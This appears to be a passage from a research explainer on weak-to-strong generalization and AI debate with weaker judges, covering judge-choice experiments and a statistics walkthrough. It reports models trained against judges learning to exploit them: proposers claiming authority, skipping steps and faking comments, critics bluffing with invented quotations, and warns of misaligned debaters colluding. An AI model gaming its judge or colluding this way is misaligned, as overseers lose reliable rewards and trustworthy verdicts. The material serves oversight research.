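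The other explanation is that the teacher has learned things the student hasn't. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues tested this with four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion. They trained all 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks, using the confidence objective. Before training, they measured each pair's similarity with CAPA, which compares two models' mistakes after allowing for their accuracy.

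Students gained less from teachers that were more similar to them, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Part of this correlation arises because students gain more from teachers that are much more accurate than they are. After controlling for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity explained about 12% of the remaining variation in gains. Measuring similarity before training can therefore warn of a small gain, but it doesn't predict the size of the gain well.

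| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |
| Estimated ceiling: the teacher or the student trained on true labels is right | 89.2% |

These teachers were smaller than their students, but they had already trained on true labels for the task, so they started 4.1 points ahead on average. A debate judge that knows less than the debaters does not have this advantage.

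The ceiling of 89.2% is higher than the accuracy of a student trained on true labels because the teacher correctly answers some questions that such a student gets wrong. The student trained on the teacher's labels recovered 3.3 of 7.1 points, or 46% of the gap, by the usual measure, but only 33% of the gap to the higher ceiling.

Goel and colleagues separated the two explanations by sorting the test questions into four groups. The shares below follow from the average accuracies.

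| | Student trained on true labels is right | Student trained on true labels is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher is right | 76.3% of questions | 2.9% |
| Teacher is wrong | 10.0% | 10.8% |

On questions that the teacher got wrong but the student trained on true labels got right, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute these correct answers to elicitation, since the teacher didn't know them. On questions that the teacher got right but the student trained on true labels got wrong, the student trained on weak labels was right 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the teacher. Given each group's share of the questions, the first group contributes about 7 percentage points of accuracy and the second about 1. Both processes may contribute, but elicitation matters much more here.

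The 42.2% probably overstates how much the student learned from the teacher. Two copies of the same model trained on the same true labels would answer some questions differently, so a student could get some of these right by chance. The student may also have been able to answer some questions in the 71.9% group correctly before any training. Training a second student on true labels with a different random seed would show how much of the 42.2% is due to chance.

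### Why disagreement can measure the gain

The student has to disagree with its teacher somewhere in order to surpass it. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions the gain is at least as large as this disagreement. They measure error as the average squared distance between a model's predictions and the truth. Let *W* be the teacher's error, *S* the trained student's error, and *M* the misfit, which is the average squared distance between the student's predictions and the teacher's. Then

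$$S \le W - M$$

The theorem treats each model's full set of predictions as a point in space. It assumes that the student can only reach points in a convex set, meaning a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. It also assumes that the truth lies in that set and that training takes the student to the point nearest the teacher's labels. Expanding the square gives

$$W = S + M + 2c$$

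where *c* is the average of (truth − student) × (student − teacher). If the student moved a small fraction *t* of the way towards the truth, it would stay inside the set, and its squared distance from the teacher would change by 2*tc* + *t*²*S*. This change can't be negative, because the student is already at the nearest point. That holds for every small *t* only if *c* is zero or positive, so *W* is at least *S* + *M*.

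For example, suppose the student can reach any point on a floor and the truth is on the floor. The teacher's labels are 3 metres to one side of the truth and 4 metres above the floor, so the teacher's squared error is 25. The student moves to the point directly below the teacher's labels, where the misfit is 16 and the student's squared error is 9. The student has copied only the part of the teacher's error that it could reproduce, which is the 3 metres to the side.

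The convexity assumption is reasonable when training changes only a model's last linear layer, but less so when it changes the whole model. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification and partly relaxes this assumption by averaging several strong models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) also links greater misfit to larger gains, without requiring a convex set.

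Charikar and colleagues found in their experiments that the student's gain over its teacher closely matched the misfit between them. They suggest choosing the teacher with the smallest difference between its error and its misfit with the student. If one teacher has an error of 0.20 and a misfit of 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.18. If another has an error of 0.25 and a misfit of 0.10, the limit is 0.15, which is lower even though the teacher is less accurate. But a developer needs true labels to measure the teacher's error, and can measure misfit only after training the student. High misfit alone isn't a reason to choose a teacher, because bad labels can also be hard to fit.

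Teacher quality still matters in these theories. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's accuracy and concludes that the teacher must generalise well and give well-calibrated probabilities. It also warns against training the student for too long on the teacher's labels.

### The role of pre-training

If elicitation explains most of the gain, a student that hasn't yet learned much should fail to surpass its teacher. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their students were 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. The teachers were models of about 1 billion parameters, and the task was to predict which replies are more helpful or harmless.

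The earliest students, including roughly the first 15 versions of Pythia, did poorly. Later ones surpassed their teachers, and the improvement then levelled off. Pre-training loss was a worse predictor of a student's success than how well a linear classifier could read the right answers from the student's activations.

This supports elicitation, but the design largely ruled out the other explanation in advance. The researchers trained only a linear layer on top of each student and left the rest of the model unchanged, so the student couldn't develop new internal features from the labels.

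Yao and colleagues also analysed a simplified mathematical model of the process. Leaving out a term that vanishes as the number of dimensions grows, the student's expected error after *T* training steps is at most

$$r^T D_0 + (1 - r^T)\,D_\infty, \qquad D_\infty = \frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\varphi^2}{\mu^2}$$

*D*<sub>0</sub> is a limit on the error at the start, and *r* is slightly below 1, so the weight shifts from *D*<sub>0</sub> to *D*<sub>∞</sub> as training continues. *D*<sub>∞</sub> depends on the teacher's systematic bias, *φ*, so more training can't remove the effect of a biased teacher. Doubling *φ* quadruples the second part of *D*<sub>∞</sub>. The other symbols describe the step size (*δ*), the training noise (*G*) and the shape of the problem (*μ*). The limit holds only if pre-training has already brought the student close enough to the truth. In simulations, well-prepared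 students quickly beat their teachers but slowly drifted back towards the teachers' error when training went on too long.

### Using debate to improve the labels

Better labels should help the student, and debate is one way to get them. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt that explored both debates between AI models and ensembles, which combine the predictions of several teachers. In its ensemble results on science questions, more accurate labels didn't always improve the student. Combining small GPT-2 teachers raised the labels' accuracy from 66.1% to 68.9%, but the largest student stayed at 68.2%. With medium-sized teachers, the labels improved from 69.4% to 71.4%, and the largest student improved from 73.0% to 73.8%.

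Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave the teacher debate transcripts. Two copies of Qwen-14B argued for opposite answers over three turns. A Qwen-7B teacher trained on true labels with a transcript attached to each question, then labelled new questions that also had transcripts attached. The full method averaged the labels of four teachers, each given a different debate about each question. The student, also Qwen-14B, then trained on the averaged labels.

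| Task | Teacher without debate | Student, ordinary weak labels | Student, one teacher with debates | Student, four teachers with different debates | Student, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 91.7% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ (short articles) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 88.7% | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA (everyday situations) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 88.8% | 89.8% |
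| AnthropicHH (preferred replies) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% |

On SciQ, the full method raised accuracy by only 1.1 points. Because the whole gap was 3.4 points, this increased the share of the gap recovered from 44% to 76.5%. The result on AnthropicHH means little, because even the student trained on true labels was barely better than guessing.

Most of the gain came from combining teachers. When teachers read only one debate per question, the student improved by at most 0.2 points. Four teachers that had all read the same debate did little better than one, so the variety of arguments seems to have mattered. Lang and colleagues didn't compare this with four teachers that had read no debates, which would have shown how much debate contributed. Debates longer than three turns made the student less accurate, apparently because Qwen-14B struggled to follow long transcripts.

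The debaters were also copies of the student's base model. This lets the teacher use the student's knowledge, but it may make the teacher's mistakes more like the student's. If the student's model were deceptive, its arguments could influence the labels meant to correct it.

Burns and colleagues also tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples on which the teacher was most confident. This helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but not when 70% to 80% were. The human debate verdicts that Carro and colleagues collected are about as accurate as the labels for which this filtering helped.

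### What carries over to choosing a debate judge

A teacher can be useful even when many of its labels are wrong, because the student learns from the whole set and may not learn the scattered errors. A judge's error directly affects the answer it is judging. Suppose a proposer answers 80 of 100 two-option questions correctly, and two candidate judges, each answering the questions alone, disagree with it on 20.

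| Candidate judge | Disagrees where the proposer is wrong | Disagrees where the proposer is right | Judge's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 5 | 90% |
| Second | 3 | 17 | 66% |

Both judges disagree with the proposer equally often, but only the first judge's disagreements are usually justified. If the second judge were used as a teacher, its student might not learn many of those 17 mistakes. As a judge, it would reject 17 right answers unless the debate changed its verdict, and it would still accept 17 of the 20 wrong ones.

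In both cases, the useful difference is knowledge that the stronger model lacks. A developer can look for it by testing candidate judges on questions the proposer gets wrong, while also counting the correct answers the judges reject. Goel and colleagues' results are a reason to run this test, but they don't show that an unrelated judge does better in debate, because none of the teacher models in their study judged an argument.

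The share of the gap that a student recovers is also a poor measure of its teacher's ability to judge. Much of the recovery comes from what the student already knew, and the teacher never has to decide which of two persuasive arguments is sound.

Systematic errors are a problem in both a teacher's labels and a judge's verdicts, because a student can learn them and a debater can exploit them. A model trained by reinforcement learning on a judge's verdicts can search for answers that the judge wrongly accepts. A student in weak-to-strong training can't do this with its teacher, because the teacher finishes labelling before the student starts learning.

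## Training debaters against a fixed weaker judge

A judge's accuracy on finished transcripts measures how well it evaluates answers that were not adapted to fool it. In training, the model learns to give whatever answers the judge accepts, so it can earn reward from the judge's consistent mistakes.

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 problems right, and the judge accepts all 50. The judge also accepts five wrong answers because they sound confident, and rejects the other 45. It is 95% accurate, which would be excellent for checking transcripts. But in training, the confident wrong answers get a reward and the rejected ones don't, so the model learns to write all its wrong answers confidently. The judge now accepts all 100 answers and is 50% accurate, although it hasn't changed. The model also no longer has an incentive to solve the problems, because right and wrong answers get the same reward.

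Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, produced this effect by training a small Qwen3 model on its own verdicts, with no critic. The problems were grade-school mathematics, and the answer format kept the model from reasoning at length, so its accuracy was low. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. If *a* is the model's accuracy, *t* the share of right answers accepted and *f* the false positive rate, the judge overstates accuracy by

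$$(1-a)f - a(1-t) \le 1-a$$

A judge can therefore overstate the accuracy of a model that is right 20% of the time by up to 80 points, and that of a model that is right 90% of the time by at most 10. When Zhou let the models reason step by step, they started at 76% to 88% accuracy and the overstatement was 9 to 13 points. The danger is greatest on tasks that the model mostly fails, which are often the ones a developer most wants to train it on.

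### How Google DeepMind trained its debaters

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic can prevent this kind of exploitation. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that was not trained during the experiment. The problems resembled those of the AIME mathematics competition, and half were held back for validation. On its own, the judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems. The debaters' model began training slightly below that level and soon passed it.

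Each debate worked as follows:

1. The proposer reads a problem, reasons in private, and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. The proposer's reward *r* is the share of the eight votes that accept its answer. The critic's reward is 1 − *r*, so the two rewards always add up to 1.

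Averaging eight votes smooths out random variation in the verdicts, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

To work out how much a turn contributed to the result, the training procedure picks one turn at random and keeps the earlier ones fixed. It then samples several versions of that turn and plays each debate to the end. If three critiques of the same solution win two, five and seven of the eight votes, training makes the model more likely to write critiques like the third. About half of each batch trains the proposer and the rest trains the critic, and both update the same weights.

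Once the model is deployed, the developer keeps only the proposer's first answer. In their post about the work, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and they accept that it may lie. The judge therefore has to resist misleading criticism as well as misleading solutions.

### What the critic changed

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Judge's MCC during training | Accuracy after the peak |
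|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Fell steadily | Fell |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% | Stable for much longer | Stayed near the peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | No judge | Levelled off |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on true answers. This percentage is imprecise because the ceiling, the result of training on true answers, comes from a single training run. If the ceiling were 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered about 66%. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

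The stable accuracy after the peak matters more than the two extra points. A developer who needs a judge has no answer key, and so can't see when accuracy peaks. The developer will probably train for too long, which lowers accuracy if there is no critic but lowers it only slightly if there is one.

Part of that stability may come from slower training, which would also slow exploitation. To keep the two roles stable, the researchers cut the learning rate in debate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the proposer to solve problems. Slower training alone doesn't obviously explain the higher peak, but a run without a critic at the same low learning rate would show how much of the benefit comes from the criticism.

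Without a critic, the proposer learned to try to persuade the judge instead of doing the mathematics. It claimed authority, skipped steps, declared problems faulty, and wrote comments as though they came from another participant. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's assessments also became more superficial, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the proposer still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem faulty, but it didn't develop the other habits.

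Exploits like these spread easily because they don't depend on the problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the data, training on true answers carried over much less well to new problems, while training with the judge lost less of its reward on them. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be the same across all questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) similarly distinguishes exploits tied to a form of answer, which carry over to new problems, from exploits tied to one answer, which don't. A debater trained with a judge that is weak on only a few problems can therefore learn a habit that affects many others.

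### Weakening the judge

To test how much the result depended on the judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off its reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the proposer exploited this judge sooner. A critic slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and a rebuttal by the proposer slowed it further.

With the rebuttal, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the standard judge with only a critic. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but fell at a similar rate, so Kenton and colleagues suggested that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. In preliminary tests, the rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge, which was already performing adequately without it.

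The critic often bluffed, for instance by inventing quotations, and the proposer's rebuttals became more emphatic and accusatory. Even so, the judge examined mathematical details more closely when it had read a rebuttal. The test covered only one kind of weaker judge, the same model with less room to think. A smaller model might lack the knowledge to use a rebuttal at all.

In another experiment, the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. When the weakened judge also faced a critic told to mislead it, the proposer still improved, but the critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing them. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild stress test, since a model prompted to mislead is easier to correct than one that has learned to hide its aims.

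### The judge's level or the size of the gap

The weakened judge was both less capable and further behind the debaters, so either difference could explain why it failed sooner. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) tried to separate these effects by training two small Qwen2.5 models against several frozen judges. The task was again grade-school mathematics, with no critic. Each judge answered only yes or no, and Wang set its threshold so that it accepted 80% of right answers at the start. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted from the smaller, 0.5-billion-parameter model.

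| Judge | Before training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 43% | 99% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 27% | 89% |

Three of these judges accepted 27% or 28% of wrong answers before training but 76% to 89% late in training. A judge's false positive rate before training therefore poorly predicts how many wrong answers it will accept once a model has trained against it. Within each family, the model exploited the larger judge less. Across all 12 pairings of model and judge, judges that were better at scoring right answers above wrong ones were also exploited less (rank correlation −0.69).

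The 3B Qwen judge was further ahead of the 0.5B model than the 7B judge was of the 1.5B model, in both size and skill, yet the 0.5B model exploited its judge 2.6 times sooner. If the gap between judge and model determined how soon the model exploits the judge, the 0.5B model should have taken at least as long as the 1.5B model.

But Wang had only 12 pairings, too few to formally separate the two explanations. In 11 of them, the judge was at least as large as the model it judged. In the other, a 0.6B judge from the newer Qwen3 series solved the problems about as well as the 1.5B model it judged. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a judge that is clearly weaker than the model in training.

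Making a judge more capable doesn't make it safe either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with judges that reason before their verdicts scored well with a stronger reference judge, while models trained with non-reasoning judges did not. The models trained with reasoning judges earned those scores by learning to produce misleading outputs, which also scored well on common benchmarks that use a model as judge. A developer who checks the trained model with one stronger judge could mistake its high scores for real improvement.

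### Why critiques needed word limits

In the first debate runs at Google DeepMind, the critic had no length limit. Its critiques grew much longer, it won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to accept longer critiques. The critic also has an advantage because it can adapt its attack to the solution it has read, while the proposer has to anticipate every possible attack.

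If the critic always persuades the judge to reject the proposer's solution, the proposer can't learn from its reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for an accepted solution and 0 for a rejected one, and the judge accepts 60% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones. Right solutions then get 0.4 more reward on average, so training favours them. If the critic persuades the judge to reject 98% of both, the average rewards are equal and training no longer favours right solutions.

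Kenton and colleagues solved this by telling the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and reducing its reward in proportion to any excess. The critic could reason privately at any length. All three limits kept training stable. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy did not fall.

With a 50-word limit, a critic may find a subtle error and not have room to explain it. An objection such as "the formula fails for *n* = 3" fits, but an explanation of a flaw in a long proof or a research plan may not. The limit protects the judge, but it also removes some of the help that debate is meant to give. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will exploit the judge unless something restricts them, and they hope that stronger judges or better protocols will allow fuller criticism.

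The right limit could also be hard to find on tasks without an answer key. A developer would notice a critic that wins every debate, but not one that wins slightly too often with bad objections.

The judge's response to good criticism was another obstacle. In a separate test, the researchers froze the proposer and trained the critic with true labels. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or that the judge changed them too rarely. A developer could check for this problem before training by giving a candidate judge sound objections and counting how often they change a wrong verdict.

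The critic's own ability matters too. *TraceForge* (Yan Wang, October 2026) reports a failed attempt to train a model using a smaller critic, which had to tell a model family's real reasoning from imitations. Within a few hundred steps, the critic had learned shortcuts that scored well on unseen examples but gave the generating model nothing to learn from, so Yan Wang switched to a critic at least as large as the generator. The report gives no measurements of the failure, and this critic was neither fixed nor a judge of debates, but it is another case where good test scores did not make a useful training signal. Sharing one set of weights, as in the DeepMind experiment, at least ensures that the critic is as large as the proposer.

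### Why other experiments came out differently

In an early success, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*) trained Llama 3 8B to debate stories that the judge couldn't read. This raised the judge's accuracy by four points, whereas training a lone consultant to persuade the judge didn't improve it. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, was much more capable than the debaters and was weaker only because it didn't have the text.

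Arnesen and colleagues also prepared the judge before training the debaters. The untuned model agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, so they fine-tuned it on human verdicts to make it less likely to agree and better calibrated.

To check whether the debaters had merely learned this judge's quirks, Arnesen and colleagues showed their arguments to GPT-4o, which wasn't used in training. The debaters' win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The trained debaters also quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had before training. Rebuttal seems to have contributed little, since the judge was 77% accurate with debates and 75% accurate when it read two opposing cases that didn't answer each other.

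In 2026, Wells and colleagues trained a proposer and critic on mathematics with a weaker judge, as Kenton and colleagues did, but their judge's verdicts got worse. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with harsh, spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more right answers. The debaters were Qwen3-30B and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B. Using the debaters' own model as the judge slowed this trend but didn't prevent it.

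Accuracy could still rise because the proposer learns from differences in reward. A judge that accepts only 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones is poor, but it rewards right solutions more often.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to task difficulty. Qwen3-30B could already solve and judge most of the problems that Wells and colleagues used. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Their own model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions. It was also more capable, and they trained all its weights.

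Critique length may matter just as much. Wells and colleagues blamed their protocol, which always rewarded the critic for a rejection and gave it the last word. The main DeepMind protocol had both features too, but it limited critiques to 150 words, while theirs allowed 768 tokens, or about 500 words. The DeepMind critic also came to dominate when it had no word limit, so the two experiments may agree more than their main results suggest.

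Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, avoided training altogether in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). They sampled 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, and had a judge score every combination. They then imitated a better-trained proposer by picking the highest-scoring of *n* solutions. If the judge ranks *N* solutions from 1 (worst) to *N* (best), the probability of picking the one with rank *k* is

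$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* is 1 and about an 18% chance when *n* is 10. If the judge's favourites are often wrong, accuracy falls as *n* rises.

This decline occurred on programming problems when Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed solutions and a weaker Qwen model judged them without a critic. Adding a critic stopped it. Adding a rebuttal improved results further on programming and visual puzzles but worsened them on formal proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques was barely better than using ordinary ones. According to a follow-up comment, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped much more than selecting the most damaging ones.

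This appears to contradict the DeepMind experiment, where preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than runs without one. The results may differ because of how strongly each method optimizes against the judge. Reinforcement learning can create new exploits and carry them from problem to problem, while picking the best of a few solutions can only select exploits the model has already sampled for that problem. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic may help only once the proposer has learned to beat an ordinary one. Its main experiment had just 28 problems, so it could also have missed a small benefit.

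Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, got a worse result with models of only 1 billion parameters, which settled into uninformative or exploitative strategies. In their protocol, one model breaks a claim into parts and another estimates the probability that each part is true. Because the estimating model also learned during training, the result is more a warning about very small debaters than evidence about fixed judges.

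### Whether the judge should be a relative

The judge and debaters in the DeepMind experiment were all Gemini models. Kenton and colleagues list this as a limitation, because the models have similar architectures and training data. A person overseeing a superhuman system, or a trusted model overseeing a much stronger untrusted one, might fail in quite different ways. But Kenton and colleagues defend the choice as realistic, since they expect developers to use current models to judge the training of the next generation. The experiment is relevant to a developer who plans to do that, but it can't show whether an unrelated judge would have withstood the debaters' training for longer.

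Zhou's experiment gives some idea of how far exploits carry over from one judge to another. Zhou trained the Qwen3 model on its own verdicts, then showed its wrong answers to other judges.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the model's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
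| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, if all three must accept | 44% | 55% |

The rise was smallest for Llama, so some of what the model learned was specific to Qwen judges. But Gemma, which is also unrelated to Qwen, accepted almost every wrong answer after training. Requiring judges from three families to agree still let through more than half of the wrong answers, and training directly against such a panel didn't solve the problem. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* describes models that refuse to give correct answers they know because their judge doubted answers of that kind. Using a jury doesn't fix this if its members share the doubt.

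Wang's results even favour a judge from the same family as the models in training. Those models were from the Qwen2.5 family, and the 7B Qwen2.5 judge held up far better than the Llama and OLMo judges of similar size. It was also the best of the three at telling right answers from wrong ones before training, which probably explains the result. In these experiments, a judge's skill at the task mattered more than its model family. None of the experiments included a critic, though, and a critic might expose mistakes that the judge shares with the model in training and would otherwise miss.

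An unrelated model may be more useful as a check on training than as the training judge. Wang showed a Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Those that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge had little effect on the Llama judge, while those that had fooled the larger ones were partly effective. A second judge that never supplies rewards can reveal exploits that work only on the first. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence, because both may be accepting the same convincing mistakes.

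Zhou found that a much stronger remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the proposer's. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt just told it to recompute the answer. This works well when the judge can solve the problems, as Zhou's could about 93% of the time. A judge that solves only 30% would have to reject most right answers, so the remedy is least useful when the judge is much weaker than the proposer.

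Debate also depends on the proposer and critic competing with each other. Kenton and colleagues warn that models that are already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge, whichever family the judge comes from. They therefore propose starting debate training while the models are still unlikely to collude, and using debates to monitor a finished model only if it was trained this way.

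## Comparing three candidate judges on labelled answers

The following example shows how a developer might choose between three judges. All the results for these judges and their critic are invented.

A developer needs a judge for a model that writes short programs. In a pilot, the developer tests three candidates on 400 of the model's answers, 240 right and 160 wrong, each to a different problem. Judge A is weaker than the model and from the same family. Judge B is also weaker, but from another family. Judge C is stronger than the model and from the same family. Each judge first reads the problem and the answer without a debate, then accepts or rejects the answer.

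### Checking the labels

The labels need checking first, because faulty ones can do particular harm in a debate. Elasky and colleagues' automated review of BigCodeBench flagged problems in 646 of its 1,140 programming tasks. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day. That gives ten dates for 1 to 10 January, but the test expected nine. A critic can truthfully warn that a sensible program will fail such a test, and be rewarded for the objection because the label is faulty.

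In earlier debates on the uncorrected tasks, judges accepted 90% of the answers labelled incorrect, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues attribute this to errors in the labels. A developer should therefore reread the problem wherever a capable judge disagrees with the label.

### The most accurate judge and the best filter

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False positive rate | Precision | Verifier gain |
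|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (weaker, same family) | 220 | 72 | 77% | 45% | 75.3% | 15.3 points |
| B (weaker, another family) | 206 | 40 | 81.5% | 25% | 83.7% | 23.7 points |
| C (stronger, same family) | 232 | 56 | 84% | 35% | 80.6% | 20.6 points |

Judge A's verifier gain, a measure from Lu and colleagues, is 15.3 percentage points, which is its precision (75.3%) minus the share of all answers that were correct (60%).

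C is the most accurate judge because it rejects only 8 right answers, while B rejects 34. But B is better at filtering out wrong answers. If the model keeps trying until the judge accepts, about 16 of every 100 accepted answers will be wrong with B, compared with about 19 with C. The model will need about 163 attempts to get 100 accepted answers with B and about 139 with C.

B therefore suits a developer who can easily generate more answers, or who wants to use the verdicts as training rewards. C suits a developer who needs one verdict on each answer and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. Compared with C, B accepts 16 fewer wrong answers but rejects 26 more right ones, so B is the better choice only if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 1.6 times (26/16) as bad as rejecting a right one.

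C's lead in accuracy also depends on the share of answers that are right. With the same error rates, B would be more accurate than C on any batch where fewer than 48% of answers were right. At 30%, B's accuracy would be 78% and C's 74.5%.

### What a critic could add

The developer also has a critic, which endorses 216 of the right answers and 32 of the wrong ones. Its macro-F1 is 0.85, compared with 0.74 for A, 0.81 for B and 0.82 for C. The critic leads A by 11 points, B by 5 and C by 3. A has the most to gain from the critic, provided that it checks the critic's claims.

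A accepts 72 wrong answers and the critic endorses only 32 wrong answers, so the critic must object to at least 40 of A's mistakes. Likewise, it must object to at least 24 of C's 56 mistakes and at least 8 of B's 40. C is therefore guaranteed more help with its mistakes than B is, even though the critic's margin over C is smaller than its margin over B.

The critic also objects to 24 right answers. A judge that believed every objection would reject all of them.

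### Testing B against C

B accepted 40 of the 160 wrong answers and C accepted 56, but this difference could be due to chance. To check, the developer compares the two judges' verdicts on each wrong answer.

| | C accepts | C rejects |
|---|---|---|
| B accepts | 24 | 16 |
| B rejects | 32 | 88 |

The judges made the same decision on 112 answers, which therefore don't help to decide which judge is better. The evidence comes from the other 48. If B and C were equally likely to accept a wrong answer, each would be the one that accepted it in about 24 of those cases. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

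$$\chi^2 = \frac{(32-16)^2}{32+16} = \frac{256}{48} = 5.33$$

The *p*-value is about 0.02, meaning that two equally good judges would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time. B probably accepts fewer wrong answers, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The 95% interval for the difference in false positive rates runs from about 2 to 18 percentage points.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe McNemar's test as the standard way to compare two classifiers on the same items. A test for independent samples would treat the verdicts as coming from two separate sets of 160 answers and give a *p*-value of about 0.05. It would ignore that both judges find some answers easy and both get others wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the precision gained by pairing verdicts "free" because it requires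 no extra data.

Software may offer several versions of McNemar's test. The exact version gives a *p*-value of 0.029 here, and the mid-*p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, gives 0.021. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios and found the exact one too conservative. They recommend the mid-*p* version for any situation.

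By the same test, C's lead in accuracy is weak evidence. C gave the correct verdict on ten more answers than B, but the judges disagreed on at least 74, so the *p*-value is about 0.25 or higher. C's advantage on right answers is much clearer, with a *p*-value below 0.001 however the two judges' mistakes overlap. Their overall accuracy is similar because two real differences nearly cancel out, C's advantage on right answers and B's on wrong ones.

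The developer should decide which comparison matters before looking at the results. Testing all three pairs of judges makes it more likely that at least one *p*-value will be small by chance. Yang and colleagues corrected for this across 18 comparisons with the Holm method. For three comparisons, it requires the smallest *p*-value to be below 0.017, the next below 0.025 and the largest below 0.05.

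### What a smaller pilot would miss

With 100 answers in the same proportions, 40 would be wrong, and the judges would disagree on 12 of those 40. C alone would accept eight and B alone four. The false positive rates would still be 35% for C and 25% for B, but the *p*-value would be about 0.25.

The smallest difference that a pilot has an 80% chance of detecting is approximately

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

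where *n* is the number of wrong answers and *d* is the share on which the judges disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) derives this formula from McNemar's test. The table uses the 30% disagreement between B and C.

| Answers in the pilot | Wrong answers | Smallest difference it would reliably detect | Chance of detecting a 10-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 24 points | 21% |
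| 200 | 80 | 17 points | 37% |
| 400 | 160 | 12 points | 64% |
| 600 | 240 | 10 points | 81% |

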